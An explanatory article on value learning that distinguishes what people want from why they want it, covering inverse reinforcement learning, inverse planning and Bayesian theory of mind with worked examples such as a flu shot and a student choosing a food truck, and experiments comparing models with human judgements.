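# Can AI systems infer why people want things, and not only what they want?

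## What is the difference between what a person wants and why they want it?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to get a machine to work out what people care about, so that it can act for them without anyone having to write down every wish. Most methods start with a record of what a person did. The designers assume that the person was acting more or less sensibly in pursuit of something, and the program searches for the wants that would best explain the record. The usual output is a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much the person wants it. The best-known methods are called inverse reinforcement learning because they reverse ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score under it.

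A score for how much someone wants something leaves out why they want it. People constantly infer one another's reasons, mostly without noticing. Whether an AI system can do this too, and whether it would then learn people's values more reliably, are questions for philosophy and psychology as much as for computer science.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she does not want flu and believes the vaccine will help. She might instead have gone because her employer requires the vaccine, or to please a partner who worries about her. A record of the visit cannot show which reason she had, but these reasons could lead her to act differently if her circumstances changed.

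| Why she went | The employer drops the rule | The clinic offers a painless spray that protects less well | A test shows she is already immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fears flu | Still gets the shot | Keeps to the needle | Stays at home |
| Her employer requires it | Stays at home | Takes the spray, if the employer accepts it | Still gets the shot |
| She wants to please her partner | Still gets the shot | Takes whichever her partner would rather she had | Still gets the shot, unless the test reassures her partner |

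Each of these cases assumes that Miriam has only one reason. She may well have all three, and then her visible behavior would not change if the employer's rule ended, even though the rule had been part of her thinking.

### Goals, preferences, utilities, rewards and beliefs

Writers on the subject use several words with different meanings for what Miriam wants. A goal is a state of affairs that a person acts to bring about, such as a winter without flu. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, such as getting the shot over not getting it. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Readers can interpret the ranking as a disposition to choose, a matter of liking or a considered judgement, but under each interpretation it shows only that one option ranks above the other.

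Utility assigns a number to each outcome in the ranking, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, the relevant figure is expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A reward function scores single states and actions, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of the rewards along the way. This fits some wants badly. Tan and colleagues give the example of wanting to keep a promise. How good an action is depends on what the person promised last week, and a reward function can reflect that only if the designers include the promise in the description of the present state.

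A belief is what a person takes to be true, with more or less confidence. Beliefs are distinct from wants, but they shape how a person acts on her wants. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a man, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

Something has terminal value for a person who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for a person who wants it because it leads to something else. On de Font-Reaulx's account, the vaccine has only instrumental value for Miriam. He objects that AI researchers blur this difference when they treat reward and utility as the same quantity. He uses "reward" for how good or bad a state is in itself, and "value" for the total once its expected consequences are included.

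### Three kinds of "why"

If a friend asks Miriam why she had the shot, she would naturally name a further end, which is to avoid getting flu. The friend can then ask why she wants that, and keep asking. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. Elizabeth Anscombe also held, in *Intention* (1957), that such questions come to an end. One can always ask a person what the thing she wants is for, or in what respect it is desirable, until she gives what Anscombe called a desirability-characterisation. After that, there is no point in asking "What for?" Anscombe did not think that all such chains have to end with the same answer.

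Other answers name a property that makes the person like the option. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea. She may like the taste, or she may crave the caffeine. She would be more likely to accept decaffeinated coffee if her reason were the taste. Similarly, Miriam might choose a nasal spray over a needle because it does not hurt, without any further goal.

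The remaining kind of answer cites a fact that links the action to an end. In Schwarz's example, you are walking with an umbrella up because it is raining, which is a perfectly good reason. With the umbrella, you stay dry and warm, but your arm is at a slightly awkward angle. Without it, your hands are free, but you end up wet and cold. It rains either way, so the rain cannot be what you like about the outcome with the umbrella. You like being dry and warm, and the awkward arm counts a little against that outcome.

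Schwarz concludes that reasons have two roles. Some, such as warmth, are part of a person's system of values and determine how good an outcome is for her. Others, such as rain, bear on whether an option is likely to promote those values. He suggests that a reason in either role is something that makes a difference to expected value. The formal model of reasons he discusses, by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, covers only the first role.

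The distinction also clarifies Miriam's case, because "I don't want flu" and "My employer requires it" are different kinds of reason. Avoiding flu is an end, while the employer's rule is a fact that matters to her because she has some other end, presumably keeping her job. An AI system that mistook the fact for a value would conclude that Miriam likes following rules, just as someone observing the man with the umbrella might conclude that he likes umbrellas and offer him one on a dry day.

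### Reasons, justifications and causes

Someone who asks "Why did she do it?" may also want to know what justifies the action, rather than the person's own reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons (justifications), which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations the person acted on. Suppose a finance minister introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but if the minister is corrupt, her own reason may be that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, Miriam's shot might protect a frail neighbour, which would count in favour of it even if she never thought of the neighbour.

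False beliefs require a further distinction, between what a person takes to be their reason and what explains their action. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing favours the killing, and his belief explains it rather than any actual infidelity. Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be someone's reason, but either way, a value learning system that knows the facts about Desdemona cannot make sense of what Othello does unless it also represents what he believes about her.

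Some explanations of an action don't mention any reason the person had for it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Jess, who goes to the hospital. One could explain her visit by her goal (to reassure her father), her habits (she always goes on Tuesdays), her character (she is a dutiful daughter), or what she saw as a reason to go (her father was in intensive care). The habit explains the visit without identifying anything Jess saw as a reason for it. If Miriam goes to the clinic every October simply because it is October, a search for her present reason may find nothing.

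Anscombe used this contrast to define intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. Lilian O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "why" question, but it gives a cause rather than a reason. Someone who says "I did not know I was doing that" denies that the question applies, while someone who says "For no particular reason" accepts the question but gives no reason.

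Anscombe also imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned. If he can truthfully say that he did not care about the poison and was only doing his job, then he foresaw the poisoning but did not do it intentionally. Similarly, Miriam may know that the shot will please her partner without getting it for that reason. A person's reasons therefore cannot be inferred from her behaviour just by listing the effects of her action, even the effects she expected.

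Donald Davidson held, in a 1963 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a landmark, that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the action. A reason in his sense pairs a "pro-attitude", roughly a desire, with a belief. Somebody may have two reasons for vacuuming early in the morning (there will be no time later, and it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour) and act on only one of them. Davidson's account needs causation to identify which one. Anscombe had denied that motives are causes. Whoever is right, value learning more or less has to adopt Davidson's view, because it studies reasons to learn what would happen if they changed. The predictions about Miriam all assume that she would not have acted without the reason she acted on.

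The encyclopedia's definition of "motivating reason" is too narrow for value learning. It covers only the considerations in light of which a person acts, and so leaves out her goals and desires. A system needs to infer those too in order to predict what Miriam will do, so a broader definition would be more useful. On this definition, a reason is any consideration on which a person acts, whether a further goal, a valued property of the option, or a belief that links the action to a goal. The reason Miriam acted on is also distinct from the reason an onlooker attributes to her, and both are distinct from any explanation that a developer writes into an AI system's training data. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

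### The choice as a decision problem

Computer scientists usually write a problem like Miriam's as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations she can be in, such as healthy and unprotected in October, or in bed with flu in January. Its actions are what she can do in each state. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there. Rewards score the states and actions. A discount, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards.

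Suppose Miriam loses 2 points now from the trip and the needle, and would lose 100 points one period later if she caught flu. She believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, so going saves her an expected 6 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, those 6 points are worth 5.4 today, and going beats staying at home by 3.4. Suppose instead that she has no fear of flu, but her employer is certain to reprimand her if she skips the shot, and she would lose 6 points from the reprimand one period later. Going still beats staying at home by 3.4. The margin is the same if her motive is instead her partner's relief, which is worth 6 points to her one period later.

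People do not always take the better option, and most methods allow for this with the Boltzmann choice formula. As Tan and colleagues give it, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The "rationality parameter" β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. With a margin of 3.4 in the clinic's favor, Miriam goes there about 97% of the time if β is 1 and about 85% of the time if β is 0.5. When there are two options, only the margin between them matters, so the three stories give identical figures for any β.

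An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the explanation from the behaviour. The observer multiplies how likely each explanation seemed beforehand by how strongly it predicted what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Say the observer starts with 60% on fear of flu, 30% on the employer's rule and 10% on the partner. Miriam's visit doesn't change these figures, because every explanation predicted it equally well. The next autumn the employer drops the rule and she goes again. If she cared only about the reprimand, the trip would now lose her 2 points and gain her nothing, and the formula (with β at 1) gives a 12% chance that she would go, against 97% under the other two explanations. The observer now puts about 81% on fear of flu, 5% on the employer's rule and 14% on the partner.

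The observer now knows more about whether the employer was the reason, but still has no new evidence to separate fear of flu from the partner's influence. Fear of flu remains six times as likely, the same ratio the observer assumed at the start. Some explanations can't be told apart this way, however many choices the observer sees.

### What reward inference leaves out

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the standard problem as inferring a reward function from expert demonstrations, and traces it to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function good enough for it to behave successfully in a particular domain. An agent confined to one unchanging domain doesn't need to know why a person wants something. If the employer never drops the rule and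 nobody invents a spray, a system that gives a high score to "vaccinated" will predict what Miriam does each autumn very well.

De Font-Reaulx thinks such a system would tend to make exactly this mistake. It would infer from Miriam's choice of the vaccine that being vaccinated is rewarding to her. That gets her psychology wrong and keeps the system from taking the useful next step, which is to infer that she values being free of flu.

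The objection applies more to how people often use reward functions than to reward functions themselves. In the worked example, the reward is correctly attached to flu, and the transition probabilities represent the link from vaccine to health. De Font-Reaulx himself accepts that versions of reinforcement learning with a model of the world have the tools for this. But the designers must include flu among the states, and the probabilities must be Miriam's own, since she acts on what she believes about the vaccine, regardless of how well it works.

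Reasons-level inference would return the score along with the desires and beliefs behind it: that Miriam wants to avoid flu, that she believes the vaccine makes it less likely, and perhaps that she minds needles. A system could use these to work out what she would do about the spray or the immunity test without having seen her in either situation. Tan and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't capture why people prefer what they prefer is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways they would endorse. They base this on how preferences arise rather than on an experimental result, but Miriam's case shows why it is plausible.

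Knowing the belief behind a want also raises the question of whether an assistant should help a person get what he wants or what he would want if he knew better. De Font-Reaulx leaves this question open in his example of a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it does his health negligible harm. If a system had recorded only that this person likes cigarettes, there would be no reason to raise the question.

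Some existing work already recovers part of the "why". *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies a case similar to that of Miriam and her partner. It splits each agent's reward into an intrinsic part (what the agent wants for itself) and a level of altruism. The paper shows that even a learner who knows how altruistic everyone is cannot determine the intrinsic rewards unless it observes the agents in several different groups. Given such observations, not knowing the altruism levels adds no further ambiguity. This suggests that it would help to watch how Miriam behaves around other people when trying to infer how much of her flu shot was for her partner's sake.

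## How does inverse planning work out goals and beliefs from behaviour?

Inverse planning extends the observer's reasoning about Miriam's flu shot to whole sequences of actions. It needs a planner, a program that takes a goal and a description of the world and predicts what somebody with that goal would probably do. The observer runs the planner for each goal the person might have, then uses Bayes' rule to favour the goals whose plans best match what the person did.

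Inverse planning comes from cognitive science. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, starts with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, then suddenly turns round and runs the other way. An onlooker might think she has forgotten something or seen someone she wants to avoid. Her movements fit both explanations and many others, so the onlooker has to use some knowledge of what people tend to want and how they try to get it.

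Most of this work describes the onlooker's reasoning rather than the woman's. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) explicitly presents a theory of how people think others act, which may differ from how people really act. An AI system can use the same method to estimate the woman's actual reasons, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planner matches the way she plans.

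### Inferring a goal

In the simplest case, the agent can see everything that matters. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use a figure that moves around a 17-by-9 grid with a wall and three marked places, A, B and C. The figure loses 1 point for a straight step and about 1.4 for a diagonal step. It also loses 1 point for standing still, so it has a reason to keep moving until it reaches its goal.

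The observer starts with a prior, the probability of each goal *g* in the environment *w* before the figure moves. If nothing favours any of the three places, each gets a probability of one third.

The planner then scores every action the figure could take from its present square. The score is the value of wherever the action leads, minus the cost of the action:

$$Q_{g,w}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,w)\,V_{g,w}(s')-C(a)$$

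Here *s* is the current state, *s′* a possible next state, *C(a)* the cost of the action and *V* the value of a state to someone with goal *g*. In the maze, *V* is minus the expected cost of the rest of the journey, so squares near the goal have higher values. The Boltzmann formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(a\mid s,g,w)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{g,w}(s,a)\big)$$

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the observer has seen the actions:

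$$P(g\mid a_{1:T},w)\propto P(g\mid w)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_t,g,w)$$

The calculation is the same as for the flu shot, except that each step the figure takes adds another factor, so the observer can update the odds while the figure is still moving.

Much of the evidence comes from what the figure could have done instead. Suppose the wall has a gap that leads straight to B, but the figure walks round the end of the wall. Going round would be wasteful for someone heading to B, so B becomes less probable as the goal. If the wall has no gap, the same walk is about equally good evidence for A and B.

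The observer can also use the posterior to predict what the figure will do next, or what it would do in a new environment *w′*. The prediction is an average over the goals, weighted by how probable each one now is:

$$P(a'\mid a_{1:T},w,w')=\sum_g P(a'\mid g,w')\,P(g\mid a_{1:T},w)$$

This is an advantage over methods that learn only which action the agent takes in each state. If the wall moves, a list of the figure's old turns is little help, but an observer who knows the goal can plan a new route to it.

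### The principle of rationality

The planner is built on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality, the expectation that agents tend to pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. Without such a principle, no action would be evidence against any goal. For example, the figure that ignored the gap might still be heading for B by a route that made no sense.

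Baker and colleagues use a soft version, since the Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes. An observer who assumes a low β can explain almost any path, because any detour could be a mistake, and so learns little from it. With a high β, the observer draws strong conclusions from a few steps, even though those steps are sometimes mistakes.

Efficiency also helps to separate ends from means. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment in which infants watched an adult light up a box by pressing it with her forehead. Some saw her do it while her hands held a blanket around her, which explained why she used her forehead. Others saw her do it with her hands free, so she seemed to want to use her forehead. A week later, most of the infants who had seen her with free hands used their own foreheads, while most of the others used their hands.

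### What costs reveal about the strength of a desire

A goal is all or nothing, but people want some things more than others. An observer who knows what an action costs can often estimate how much the person wanted the result. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call the everyday version of this reasoning the naïve utility calculus. In their simplest version, the utility of a plan π is the reward of the state it ends in, minus the costs of the actions along the way:

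$$U(\pi)=R(s_G)-\sum_i C\big(\pi(s_i)\big)$$

A person who always chose perfectly would carry out a plan only if its reward outweighed its drawbacks. Suppose all an observer knows about the flu shot's value to Miriam is that it lies between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely. What the observer learns from her decision depends on how hard it is to get to the clinic.

| | The trip costs 2 points | The trip costs 8 points |
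|---|---|---|
| She goes | The shot is worth 2 to 10 (average 6) | The shot is worth 8 to 10 (average 9) |
| She stays at home | The shot is worth 0 to 2 (average 1) | The shot is worth 0 to 8 (average 4) |

Going to trouble for something is strong evidence of wanting it, and so is turning down something easy of not wanting it. An easy trip taken or a hard one refused leaves a wide range of possibilities. In the full model choices are noisy, which blurs the edges of these ranges, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer costs and rewards together:

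$$P(C,R\mid \text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid C,R)\,P(C,R)$$

Taking effort into account can also correct a misleading count of choices. In one of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' examples, a puppet takes crackers when crackers and cookies are equally close, but takes cookies when the cookies are closer. The puppet prefers crackers, but not enough to go the extra distance for them. Someone who only counted its choices would conclude that it likes both equally, because it took each once.

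An observer who knows what someone wants can also infer what they are able to do. Suppose two puppets both take cookies from a low box, leaving the crackers on a high one. An observer who knows that one of them much prefers crackers can infer that this puppet is more likely to be the one that can't climb.

However, different combinations of costs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who walks for an hour to a café may badly want the coffee, or may like walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for another explanation only when this one fails. This default is a prior, and it will be wrong for a keen walker. Even if we know how strongly Miriam wants the shot, we can't tell from that which of her three possible motives is behind it.

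### When the agent sees only part of the world

So far the agent has known where everything is. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday to a library that turns out to be locked. He probably wants a book and thinks the library is open. But he might be nearly certain it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may well know the library is closed and be heading for the drop box. A stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, so the observer has to infer both at once.

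The model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of observations the agent might make and the probability of each observation in each state. Since the agent doesn't know the true state, it has a belief, which is a probability for every state the world might be in. In a Bayesian theory of mind model, the observer treats the agent as this kind of planner and infers its beliefs, desires and perceptions from what it does.

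Let *x* be the agent's own location, which it knows, and *y* the part of the world it may be wrong about, such as whether the library is open. When the agent makes an observation *o*, it revises its belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(y)\propto P(o_t\mid x_t,y)\,b_{t-1}(y)$$

Possibilities that fit the observation gain probability and those that don't fit lose it. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, with a small chance of failing to notice something. The planner then works from the belief rather than from the facts:

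$$P(a_t\mid b_t,x_t,r)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q_r(b_t,x_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here *r* is a reward function, and *Q* averages over the worlds the agent considers possible. *Q* also includes the value of what the agent might learn on the way, so going to look can be worth the effort even if the agent finds nothing.

So there are two Bayesian calculations, one inside the other. The agent uses Bayes' rule to learn about the world, and the observer uses it to learn about the agent. For a single glance followed by a single action, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the observer's part roughly as follows:

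$$P(B_0,B_1,D,O,S\mid A)\propto P(A\mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1\mid O,B_0)\;P(O\mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the prior over the agent's initial belief *B*₀, its desires *D* and the situation *S*. To its left is the probability that the agent sees *O* in that situation, and then the probability that seeing *O* changes its belief to *B*₁. The first factor is the planner, which gives the probability of action *A* for an agent with that belief and those desires. For a longer sequence, the observer multiplies in the observation, belief-update and planner factors for every step. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) does this for players in a treasure hunt. To infer the desires alone, the observer adds up the probabilities over all the beliefs.

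Inverse planning lets an observer infer an agent's beliefs by reasoning forwards from what the agent could see and backwards from what it did. The observer can also infer things it can't see. For example, if a hungry student goes round the back of a building and doesn't return, there is probably somewhere to eat there that he likes better than the places he walked past.

### A student looks for lunch

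That student comes from the standard example in this literature. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit a campus with only two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it to the corner of a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

Suppose he has one of two sets of desires. If Mexican food is his favourite, a Mexican lunch is worth 10 points to him, a Korean one 6 and a Lebanese one 2. If Korean is his favourite, the values of the Mexican and Korean lunches are swapped. He also has one of two beliefs about the far spot. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it holds the Mexican truck and a 20% chance that it holds the Lebanese one, or the reverse. The observer starts by giving each of the four combinations of desires and belief a 25% probability. Walking from the Korean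 truck to the corner loses him 1 point, and so does walking from the corner to either truck. β is 1.

The student who prefers Mexican food and expects to find it gets 6 points if he stops at the Korean truck. If he walks on, he loses 1 point reaching the corner. He then has an 80% chance of a Mexican lunch worth 9 points after the last stretch, and a 20% chance of going back to a Korean lunch worth 5. Walking on is therefore worth 7.2 points on average, 1.2 more than stopping, and the Boltzmann formula gives a 77% chance that he does so. If he expects the Lebanese truck instead, walking on is worth only 4.8 points, and the chance falls to 23%.

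If Korean is his favourite, he should eat at once. Taking the detour only loses him 2 points, whatever he thinks is round the corner, and he takes it 12% of the time.

At the corner he sees the Lebanese truck, so he is now certain which truck is there. Going back for a Korean lunch is now worth 4 points more than going on if he prefers Mexican, and 8 points more if he prefers Korean, so he almost always turns back.

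| Favourite | Expected in the far spot | Chance that he walks on | Chance that he then turns back | Chance of both | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 19% |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 10% |
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 10% |

Since the priors are equal, each row's posterior is its chance of both actions divided by the total for all four rows (the percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding). The observer now gives an 80% probability that the student's favourite is Mexican, though there is no Mexican truck on campus, and a 72% probability that he expected to find one. With β at 2, these rise to 97% and 90%.

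The inferences about what he wants and what he expected depend on each other. If Mexican is his favourite, he probably expected to find it, because otherwise the detour made little sense. If Korean is his favourite, the detour was a mistake whatever he expected, so it gives no evidence about his expectations.

Turning back hardly affects the odds in the table, because both versions of the student like Lebanese food least. It affects them more if the observer also considers a student whose favourite is Lebanese. That student, with 10 points for Lebanese and 6 for Korean, would turn back less than 2% of the time.

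Now suppose the observer's model doesn't allow for false beliefs, so it assumes the student knows where the trucks are. If he prefers Mexican, he knows he can't have it today and should go straight to the Korean truck. The detour lowers his score by 2 points with no benefit, just as it would if he preferred Korean. The model can explain the detour only as a mistake and gives it a 12% chance in both cases, so the observer still has roughly even odds between the two preferences.

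A modeller could make the version without beliefs fit the student's path by allowing goals to change, as one of the 2009 models does. On that account, he set out for the Lebanese truck and switched to Korean on reaching the corner. But this implies that he wanted the food he rejected on sight, and that it was a coincidence that he changed his mind just as the Lebanese truck came into view.

The observer must also allow for beliefs that change. Baker and colleagues built a version in which the agent has beliefs but learns nothing from what it sees. In that version, a student who set out expecting Mexican food would still expect it when he reached the corner, and would normally keep going. To explain why he turned back, the observer has to assume that he never expected it, but then he had no good reason to make the detour.

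### The same inversion as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse planning has much in common with inverse reinforcement learning, and Baker and colleagues use the two terms almost interchangeably. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) goes further and treats theory of mind as equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning, assuming that the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs.

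The equivalence depends on that last condition. A learner that models a person with an ordinary Markov decision process assumes that she knows the true state of the world, so it has to explain everything she does by her rewards or her errors. The belief-free observer in the food-truck example is a learner of this kind. Bayesian theory of mind performs the same inversion, but its model adds perception and belief as steps between the world and the person's actions.

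Conventional inverse reinforcement learning also differs from inverse planning in letting the reward function take almost any form. People attribute a narrower range of desires to others, usually to reach an object or another person, perhaps with a stop on the way. Baker and colleagues build these expectations into their model's list of goals, so it needs less data but can't recover an unusual desire that isn't on the list.

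Adding beliefs recovers part of the "why". The model can attribute the student's trip to the corner to his hope for Mexican food and his belief that it might be there. But many people would say he went "to see which truck was there", and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no explicit goals of that sort. It predicts that he will go and look, because looking is part of the best plan, but "finding out" doesn't appear in its output. The output also doesn't show why he likes Mexican food, since the number attached to each truck would be the same whether he cares about the spices, the price or the company in the queue.

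### What the modeller has to supply

Before applying Bayes' rule, the modeller has to list the possible goals. The rule only compares explanations on that list, so the list affects the answer. Baker and colleagues show this with a version of the woman who turns and runs. If the model allows only one fixed destination, the only explanation left is that she moves erratically. If goals can change, the model can infer that she changed her mind. If there can be subgoals, it can infer that she stopped to post a letter and is now going to her next errand.

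With a long enough list of subgoals, a model can fit any path perfectly, even one with accidental detours. Someone who strays a little on the way home from work might have gone to the market, or might just have wandered. The prior deals with this by giving complicated goals a lower probability, so the model infers them only when the evidence is strong. If the person passes through the same out-of-the-way spot from several different starting points, a subgoal there becomes much more plausible.

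The list must also include motives that concern other people. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023), a cartoon robot shares a kitchen with a walking cube of cheese. The robot's reward includes the cheese's reward multiplied by a number from −3 (very hostile) to +3 (very helpful), and the observer infers this number along with the goals. The behaviour may not be enough to determine the number, because a helpful robot and an indifferent one both leave the cheese alone once it has reached the tile it wants. A model could include Miriam's concern for her partner in the same way, but only if the modeller thought of it.

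Inverse planning also needs a world model, which covers what each action does, what it costs, and what the agent can see from each place. The computer models in the 2009 maze experiments had the costs and effects of the figure's moves built in, but the human participants had not been told the costs. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that people already have such knowledge, but say future research should test this. A system watching someone in an unfamiliar job or culture may not have this knowledge.

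The priors over desires and beliefs are often close to uniform. In the 2011 food-truck model, the reward for each truck could be any of seven values from −20 to 100, which makes 343 combinations for three trucks. The student's desires also had to stay fixed throughout the episode. A uniform prior is reasonable for an invented student, but what an observer should expect of Harold at the library depends a good deal on the day of the week and the book under his arm.

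Finally, the planner has to produce predictions for every hypothesis, and finding the best plan in a POMDP is generally intractable, so modellers use approximations. Ying and colleagues use a standard search algorithm called A\*. Others use planners that search only a limited way ahead, or replace the planner with a language model that predicts what a person would do under each goal, as in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026).

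The usual planner also assumes that the person is acting to achieve her goal, not performing for an audience. Chandra and colleagues exploit this assumption by choosing the robot's moves to mislead the observer. The robot seems helpful for half the film, then turns out to have been hostile all along. A person who knew that a system was learning from her could mislead it in a similar way.

Inverse planning models cannot explain some behaviour. In five of the 78 scenes in the 2011 food-truck experiment, the student went the long way round a building when a shorter way would have given him the same view. No combination of desires and beliefs in the model made the longer route a good choice, so the model could only treat it as noise. A real student might have had a reason for it, such as avoiding someone or staying in the sun.

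## How closely do inverse-planning models match human judgements?

Psychologists test inverse planning by showing the same scenes to a model and to a group of people. The participants usually rate how likely each explanation is, and the researchers check how well the average ratings correlate with the model's. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step, and a correlation near 0 means that they have no such relation. The ratings can differ even when the correlation is 1, for example if the model's are always half as high as people's.

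A high correlation shows that the model reproduces the reasons people attribute to an agent, whether or not those are the agent's real reasons. In many experiments the agent is a shape on a screen and has no reasons. Only a few studies also measure whether the observers are right.

### Goals in a maze

In maze experiments published in 2009, Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer the goal an action serves. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched films of "aliens" walking towards one of three marked places. Each film stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. The 99 films differed in where the goals were, whether the wall had a gap, and which route the alien took.

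In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete journeys by one alien, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

Baker and colleagues compared three inverse-planning models with a simple rule that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards. They fitted each model to some of the films and scored it on others, so that flexible models would not score better just because they had more settings to adjust.

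| Model | Goal during the walk | Earlier goal, judged afterwards | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first two experiments, the last-move rule matches participants' judgements almost as well as the best model does, because most of the aliens walked fairly directly to a goal. The rule and the model differ mainly in a small group of films where the alien walks round a wall with a gap in it, then takes a step that fits goals A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The last-move rule doesn't take the detour into account, so it rates A and B about equal.

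The third experiment separates the models more clearly. Some of the aliens made a detour through the same unmarked square from several starting points, and participants came to expect the detour on the next journey too. They were more confident when the detour was longer, and they didn't infer that the square was a stop when the alien had only been avoiding a wall. The last-move rule can't predict the detour on a new journey because it doesn't include a lasting goal.

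No single model matches people's judgements best in all three experiments. People seem to think in terms of changing goals in some tasks and planned stops in others, and the experiments don't show how they choose between them. Baker and colleagues also fitted the model's settings separately for each task.

### Desires and beliefs together

The aliens could see the whole maze, so observers did not need to consider false beliefs. The 2017 study by Baker and colleagues used the scenario of the student looking for lunch, so participants had to infer a belief as well as a desire. Sixteen people watched 73 scenes, then rated how much the student liked each food truck and what he had expected, before he set out, to find in the far parking spot.

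Two of the rival models were "lesioned", meaning that the researchers removed one part of the full model. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in the other, he doesn't mind how far he walks. A third rival used only movement cues, such as whether the student moved towards a truck or away from it. It did not represent his mind, and the researchers set the weight of each cue by fitting it to participants' ratings.

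A second experiment, with 176 people recruited online, reversed the problem. The participants knew that the agent liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, but they couldn't see where the three carts were. The Afghan and Burmese carts might also be closed. The participants had to work out from the agent's path what he had seen.

In one scene, he looks at the north cart, goes to look at the west one, then returns to the north cart and eats there. If the north cart had been Afghan and open, he would have stopped there at once. He also stops searching after seeing the west cart, which makes sense if it was the Afghan one and was closed. So the north cart is probably Burmese, and the Colombian one is in the east, where he never looked. Most participants and the model reached this conclusion.

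| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that assumes the student has no false beliefs can't predict people's judgements about beliefs, and it also predicts their judgements about desires less well. This suggests that people use what they infer about one to work out the other. Predictions get similarly worse when the model ignores the effort of walking, so people also seem to take that effort into account.

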